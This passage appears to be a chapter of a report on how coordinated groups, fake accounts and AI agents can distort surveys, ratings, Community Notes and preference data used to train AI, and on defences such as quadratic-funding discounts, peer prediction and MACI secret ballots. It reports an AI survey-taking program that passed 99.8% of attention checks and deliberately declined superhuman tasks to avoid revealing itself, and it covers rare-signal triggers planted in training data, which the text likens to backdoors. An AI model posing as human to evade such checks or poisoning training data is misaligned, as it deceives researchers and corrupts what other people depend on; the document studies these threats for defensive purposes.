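Survey companies have long tried to catch bots by their behaviour, using attention checks, looking for contradictory answers and measuring how respondents type. Westwood showed how far AI had weakened these checks by building a program that takes surveys on its own. It gives each fake respondent an age, income, education and home state, remembers earlier answers, and types with plausible mistakes.

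Using OpenAI's o4-mini model, the program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that few people can do, such as reciting the US Constitution, where success would have suggested that it wasn't human. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents.

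Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a panel that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. One author works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) studied AI-agent responding on seven platforms in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave the same survey to AI agents and to 211 people they watched in person, then kept the five tests that best separated the two groups.

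| Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Amazon's Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |
| AI agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey | 100% |
| AI agent whose designer had seen it (four tests) | 0% |

Some of the failures on the platforms probably came from people who looked up or pasted answers. The agent that escaped detection took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. Running it to collect the payment would lose money, but that loss would hardly deter anyone who wants to change the result. Fifty-two such respondents would cost about $324 to run, plus the cost of getting them into the sample.

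Real participants who ask a chatbot for help are a separate problem. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted ones. The study didn't cover other chatbots, and AI use varies greatly by platform. Xu and Malkin's *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a series of surveys with 250 respondents, found AI help in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk.

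Two of Sehgal and colleagues' findings are more worrying for preference labels than the overall rate. Over half of the assisted submissions used AI for something personal, such as an attitude or a preference. About half involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check because it covers only open-ended questions. The most effective test in Zhang and colleagues' study measured typing, but a labeler who clicks on A or B doesn't type. Developers could add written questions or look for patterns across all of a person's answers. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that such patterns can reveal AI use.

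### A registry with hardly any ratings left

Filtering data after collecting it works only if enough honest data remain. ERC-8004, live since January 2026, is a set of public blockchain registries that give AI agents identities and let others rate them. Owners can't rate their own agents, but they can get round this by opening another wallet. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every rating on three blockchains up to mid-May. They flagged reviewers as likely Sybils if their wallets received their first funds from a common source.

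| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no rating left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared source of funds doesn't prove that one person controls a group, since separate people could get their first money from the same place. But many of the flagged groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

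The registry fails the cost condition. On Base, the median cost of pushing an agent's average score past 90 out of 100 was $0.0027, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times as much. Xiong and colleagues recommend making influence more expensive as the stakes rise, for example with a deposit that a reviewer loses after a successful dispute. They also suggest capping the influence of each funding source and tying each rating to a verifiable interaction.

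Personhood checks can't simply carry over to a registry like this one. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no body to tie an identity to and that its operator can copy it at almost no cost.

### What a verified person can still do

A perfect identity check shows that 30 votes came from 30 people, but not that those people voted according to their own opinions. According to *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), the guarantees of systems such as World ID hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share their credentials and AI agents can't generate them. A market for verified identities already exists. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Leib Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs.

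Under a strict check, an attacker therefore pays for a person's cooperation instead of an account. If people will lend their identities for $20 each, the ten accounts in the financial news example cost $200 instead of $2.60, which is still far below $100,000. The lender may not have to do anything, because an AI agent could use the credential for them. World has outlined checks for agents that act on a person's behalf, which could limit how many agents one person sends but not show whether the person agrees with what an agent says.

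Strict checks can also change the result by turning honest people away. Suppose 1,000 honest people vote on a principle and 200 of them lack the document that a check requires. If 160 of those 200 and 360 of the other 800 support the principle, it has 52% support. With the check, support falls to 45% and the principle fails.

Other people may have the document but not want to use it. Adler and colleagues warn that credentials support free expression only if people trust them to be private. A dissident who has to log in with a government credential before voting on how a model should discuss that government may well stay away, even if the cryptography is sound.

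## Limiting coordinated input without penalising real agreement

Suppose thirty nurses prefer answer B because it matches what they see at work, and a drug company pays thirty other people to pick B. All sixty pass a perfect identity check, and the two groups submit identical labels. A filter that uses only those labels can't discount the company's recruits without also discounting the nurses.

An organiser can try to distinguish coordinated input from real agreement using other evidence, such as how participants answered other questions, what they expected others to say, or how accurate they have been before. The organiser can also hide each person's answers from anyone who might pay for them.

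### Discounting people who often agree

The subsidy in quadratic funding, covered in the section on voting, comes from pairs of donors. If two donors give $c_i$ and $c_j$ to a project, they add $2\sqrt{c_ic_j}$ to its subsidy. Ten donors who each give $10 form 45 pairs, and each pair adds $20, for the total of $900 in the earlier example.

In 2019 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed a smaller subsidy for pairs who often support the same projects. Let $S_{ij}$ be the sum of $\sqrt{c_ic_j}$ over every project the pair supports. The organiser multiplies each subsidy from that pair by

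$$\frac{M}{M+S_{ij}},$$

where $M$ is a constant. The pair's total subsidy then stays below $2M$ however much the two donors give, so this design is called pairwise-bounded quadratic funding. With $M$ at $10, ten donors have these effects:

| Each donor gives $10 to | Subsidy without the discount | Subsidy with it |
|---|---|---|
| One project | $900 | $450 |
| Ten projects | $9,000 | $818 |

Ten names can draw at most $900 in total. But the limit grows with the number of pairs, so 100 names could draw up to $99,000. The discount also applies equally to ten programmers who honestly value the same ten projects and ten accounts with one owner.

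Joel Miller, Glen Weyl and Leon Erichsen proposed discounting whole groups in *Beyond Collusion Resistance* (2022). In the simplest version, the organiser adds up the contributions within each group before taking the square root:

$$\left(\sum_g\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}c_i}\right)^2.$$

If the ten donors belong to ten different groups, their $100 raises $1,000 as before. It raises $200 if they form two groups of five, and only $100 if they all belong to one group. The rationale is that people with close ties can already organise a collection among themselves, so they need less help from a sponsor. An attacker can respond by giving the accounts different histories so that they seem to belong to different groups.

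Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, used the pairwise discount in earlier rounds and had adopted a version of cluster matching by 2024. Its rounds can't show how well either discount worked alone, because Gitcoin also screened wallets and removed suspected Sybils, and it had no list of the donors who were actually colluding.

A developer could apply the same idea to labels by giving each group of labelers a number of votes equal to the square root of its size. The thirty recruits would then count as about 5.5 people, and so would the thirty nurses.

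### Requiring agreement from people who usually disagree

In Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Polis's group-aware consensus has a similar aim but sorts people into separate groups, whereas Community Notes places each rater on a continuous scale.

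Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the core formula. It predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful):

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_uf_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is the user's generosity, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which in practice usually reflects politics. The note's score, $i_n$, is its helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint, and it normally must be above 0.40 for the note to appear. The algorithm fits all these numbers to the ratings, with a penalty on large values.

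For a single note, the calculation amounts to drawing a line through the ratings and reading its height at the middle of the scale. Suppose everybody at +0.5 rates a note 1, everybody at −0.5 rates it 0, and $\mu+i_u$ is 0.2 for all of them. Without the penalty, the line's height in the middle is 0.5. Subtracting 0.2 gives the note a score of 0.3, so it stays hidden. Another thousand supporters at +0.5 wouldn't change the line. The thirty nurses, however sincere, would have just as little effect if they all held the same position on the scale.

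A coalition can get round this by appearing diverse. A rater's position depends only on their past ratings, so members can first rate other notes to spread themselves across the scale, then all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, simulated this with real data from X. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median score, up to 10.7% could pass the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. Among all notes below the threshold, the share was up to 31.6%. They estimate that ten such ratings would cost about $30.50, nearly all of it for phone plans to verify the accounts.

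These figures apply only to the core formula. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and after this research it added a check based on ratings it requests from contributors. If a note scores much worse on the requested ratings than on all its ratings, it stays hidden. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate, so they need many more accounts. At a sampling rate of 1%, they would need about a hundred times as many.

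Hiding good notes may be easier than promoting bad ones. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. A minority of 5–20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. When about 12% of raters always marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating, no helpful note appeared at all. The algorithm removes raters who often disagree with the final verdicts, but at that share the hostile raters had changed the verdicts. Even when every rater was honest, requiring broad agreement kept more than 40% of helpful notes hidden in the larger simulations.

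*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes giving raters different amounts of influence. It multiplies each note's estimated quality, $i_n$, by $\rho_u$, which measures how closely a rater's scores follow that quality after allowing for viewpoint. In tests on 45 million real ratings, the method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard method's accuracy on heavily rated notes. Simulated coordinated attacks also moved the targeted notes' scores much less than under the standard method. However, the method has no outside standard of quality, so an honest rater with unusual standards can lose influence too.

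### Community ratings as training data

These ratings now also train AI. X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe X's own note writer, which uses a version of Grok trained on what people had previously found helpful. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes that appeared publicly. People's ratings still determine which notes appear, but a coalition that manipulated them could also influence how the model writes later notes. Neither Miller and colleagues nor Selvam and colleagues measured how many false ratings that would take.

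The writer also withdraws notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but a few people who rate quickly could get a note withdrawn before others see it.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed a more general method, reinforcement learning from community feedback. Its reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate an answer, rather than one overall score. A developer could then reward answers that every kind of user is likely to find helpful. A one-sided bloc would mainly change the prediction for its own kind of user, though a coalition that had spread its members across several kinds could change several predictions.

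### Paying for informative answers

Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's answers, so the organiser doesn't need to know the truth. The output-agreement methods mentioned earlier are its simplest form, and a group can defeat them by always picking option A without reading anything.

Scoring across several questions stops labelers from earning money by all picking the same option every time. The organiser pays two labelers based on how often their answers match on the same question, minus how often they match on different questions. People who always pick A match 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. But a group can agree on a simple rule that gives varied answers, such as always picking the longer response. Its members then match every time on the same question but only about half the time on different ones, so they earn at least as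 much as careful labelers.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, mentioned in the opening section, asks for two reports: an answer, and a prediction of how many people will give each answer. It pays for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. As Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, set it out, a person who gives answer $k$ earns

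$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\sum_j\bar x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}.$$

Here $\bar x_k$ is the share of people who gave answer $k$, $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of people's predictions of that share, and $y_j$ is the person's own prediction for answer $j$. The second term rewards accurate predictions. In a large group, telling the truth is each person's best strategy if the others also tell the truth.

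The method can reward a coalition within an honest group. Take the 100 labelers again, 73 of whom pick A, and suppose everyone predicts that 20% will pick B. Now 30 recruits join, make the same prediction and pick B:

| | Share picking B | Payment for picking B | Payment for picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labelers | 27% | 0.29 | −0.11 |
| With 30 recruits | 44% | 0.64 | −0.50 |

The recruits earn a bonus because they make B more common than people expected. Payments in this version always add up to zero, so the bonus comes from the people who honestly picked A. It would shrink if people learned to expect the bloc. A community would also earn it if outsiders underestimated how common its view was.

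Mytsyk and colleagues use the truth serum to train a language model that tends to adopt the user's opinion. In place of people's answers, they use 64 answers that the model gives to the same question, each with a prediction about the others. After training, the model changed its true/false answers under pressure from the user 4% of the time, down from 23%, and answered 93% of the questions correctly under that pressure, up from 80%.

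They also proved that a very large group whose answers all follow one agreed rule can't earn more from the first term than it would by telling the truth. A rule that assigns the same answer to people with different beliefs earns strictly less, and one that always assigns the same answer earns nothing. But a group in which everyone reports the opposite of what they believe earns exactly as much as an honest one. The theorem doesn't cover a bloc that follows its own rule among honest people, as the recruits do. Its assumption that everyone follows the same rule fits 64 answers from one model better than it fits 130 people.

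### Making influence depend on a record

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami took a different approach in *The Influence Limiter* (2007), which deals with systems that recommend films or products. Instead of paying raters, it limits how far each one can move a recommendation until they have proved useful. In simplified form, a rater starts with a small reputation $R$. When they suggest changing the predicted chance that Ann will like a film from $q$ to $p$, the system moves it only part of the way, to

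$$(1-\beta)\,q+\beta\,p,\qquad \beta=\min(1,R).$$

After Ann rates the film, the rater's reputation rises if their suggestion would have reduced the squared error and falls if it would have increased it. The rise is $\beta$ times the reduction.

Suppose $R$ is 0.01, the system predicts a 50% chance that Ann will like a film, and the rater says 100%. The prediction moves only to 50.5%. If Ann likes the film, $R$ rises to 0.0125, and otherwise it falls to 0.0025. After 21 such correct suggestions in a row, the rater would have full influence.

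The rule limits the harm from false names as well as from coalitions. When a rater increases the prediction error, their reputation falls by at least that amount. It can't fall below zero, so the net harm they do over time can't exceed their starting reputation. A thousand false names that each start with a reputation of 0.001 can together do no more net harm than one completely wrong prediction. An attacker can do more damage only after improving other predictions by at least as much. But the rule counts all errors equally, so an attacker could be right about many unimportant films and then mislead people about an important one.

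The rule has the same two drawbacks as the track-record methods described earlier. Honest newcomers have little influence at first, and questions of value have no standard of accuracy for checking answers. A developer could instead test whether labelers' answers predict the views of a random panel, but people with minority views would then lose influence for answering honestly.

### Keeping votes secret from buyers

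Keeping votes secret can hinder vote buying without anyone having to tell the nurses and the recruits apart. If voters can't prove how they voted, the company can't check whether the recruits voted as they were paid to, but the nurses can still choose B.

Merely hiding votes from the public isn't enough, because a recruit could film the screen while voting. Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI), a protocol that Buterin proposed in 2019, makes such evidence worthless:

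1. Each verified voter registers a digital key for signing votes.
2. Voters post encrypted votes on a blockchain, and only a coordinator can decrypt them.
3. At any time, a voter can send an encrypted message that replaces their key. Votes signed with the old key after that don't count.
4. The coordinator counts the valid votes and publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof that the count followed the rules.

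A recruit can show the company a vote for B and the key that signed it, but the company can't tell whether the recruit had already replaced that key. The proof also stops the coordinator from inventing votes or changing the count. However, the coordinator sees every vote and could help a buyer check them. A buyer can take over someone's registration from the start, so the real person never controls a key. A company could also promise every recruit a bonus if B wins, without having to check anyone's vote. Secrecy doesn't affect people who cooperate because they want the same result.

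The rest of a preference project also has to protect secrecy. Organisers often publish individual responses without names so that outsiders can check the result. A buyer could then tell each recruit to answer 20 unimportant yes-or-no questions in a particular pattern. Twenty questions allow more than a million patterns, so the buyer could find each recruit's row in the published data and read the answer it paid for. X publishes Community Notes ratings after 48 hours, which lets researchers study manipulation but also lets buyers check the ratings they paid for. Publishing only totals, with a proof that they are correct, would avoid this, but researchers would lose the data they need to detect coalitions.

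### The case for coordination

Research on algorithmic collective action treats coordination as a legitimate way for people to influence companies that train models on their data. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives examples of goals, such as better conditions for gig workers and more exposure for lesser-known musicians. A single person's data makes almost no difference to a large model, so people who want to change it have to act together.

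Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, set out the theory. A fraction $\alpha$ of the population adds an agreed signal to its data, such as an unusual character in a document, and gives that data a chosen label. If the company trains the best possible classifier, the probability that the signal produces the chosen label is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi,$$

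where $\xi$ is how often the signal appears in everybody else's data. If one person in a thousand takes part and only one in 100,000 other documents contains the signal, the group succeeds at least 99% of the time. As with the backdoors described earlier, this works because the signal is rare.

Hardt and colleagues tested this with freelancers' résumés and a small language model that predicted each person's skills. When participants could change both the text and the skill label, fewer than 125 of 25,000 résumés (0.5%) were enough. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that had the target skill, or 1–5% of the whole dataset. Even then, they couldn't reliably make the target skill the model's top prediction.

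Several other things weakened the effect:

- **Less training.** Groups were less successful when the company trained the model for fewer rounds.
- **Poor coordination.** In *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a group with 0.5% of the data fell from nearly 100% success to below 60% when many members used the wrong character and label. A group half that size did better when only 10% of its members made mistakes than the larger group did with 40%.
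- **Rival groups.** Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, found that a second group could reduce the first group's success by as much as 75%. Two groups with different goals and different characters still got in each other's way, because the model's software read both characters as the same symbol.
- **Privacy protection.** Differentially private training limits how much any one record can affect a model and adds random noise. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, found that stronger privacy meant groups needed more members, in tests on four datasets. It also made the companies' models less accurate.

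*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to any number of groups. A group's guaranteed success depends on its own size, the size of the others, and whether their data supports or contradicts the link it wants to create. Groups with similar aims can help each other without merging. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) finds that members can pool their data to work out which strategy will succeed, and that larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

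These experiments used classifiers and recommendation systems, not reward models, so the shares don't transfer directly to RLHF. The experiments still show that a defence against hostile coalitions can also weaken workers who have no other influence over a platform. Solanki and colleagues warn that companies could use privacy as a pretext for this, though they found no evidence that any company had done so.

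### Where organising becomes manipulation

An organiser who wants to allow some kinds of coordination and forbid others needs a rule. The most obvious tests all make mistakes in both directions:

| Test | Manipulation that would pass | Organising that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each account belongs to a different person | A company pays thirty real people to pick B | A union official submits answers that absent members have approved |
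| Everyone reports sincerely | A company pays only people who already prefer B to take part | Freelancers add an agreed character and a false label to protest against a hiring algorithm |
| The group discloses its coordination | A company openly buys votes | Workers hide a campaign because they fear dismissal |
| Nobody gets paid for an answer | An employer pressures staff to pick B | Drivers compensate colleagues who lose income by joining a protest |

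An organiser can apply the first test more easily than the others. It can't observe sincerity, and many people think it's acceptable in ordinary elections to vote for a second choice to keep out a third. Disclosure lets an organiser report results with and without an organised group, but it is safer for people who already have public influence than for people who don't. Disclosure may also defeat a campaign that relies on a hidden signal, because the company would then know what to filter out.

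Karan and colleagues, in their paper on two collectives, object to calling everyone who changes their data an attacker and everyone who stops them a defender, because those words assume that the system is good for everybody and worth defending. But a well-intentioned campaign can still harm people. If a signal makes a classifier list a skill that a freelancer doesn't have, an employer may hire that freelancer over a better-qualified applicant. When the system is a shared language model, the harm may reach millions of users who never heard of the campaign.

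The right test also depends on what the organiser asked for. If labelers are supposed to give independent evidence about a fact, thirty people who copied one answer provide little more evidence than one person, even if all of them are sincere. If the organiser asked what the public wants, a campaign that persuades thirty people has changed thirty real preferences, and there is no good reason to count them as fewer. The strongest case for exclusion is against participants who weren't free to answer differently because someone had bought or forced their answer. A secret ballot protects that freedom better than a statistical discount does, because it stops a buyer from checking how someone answered and still counts the nurses' thirty votes in full.
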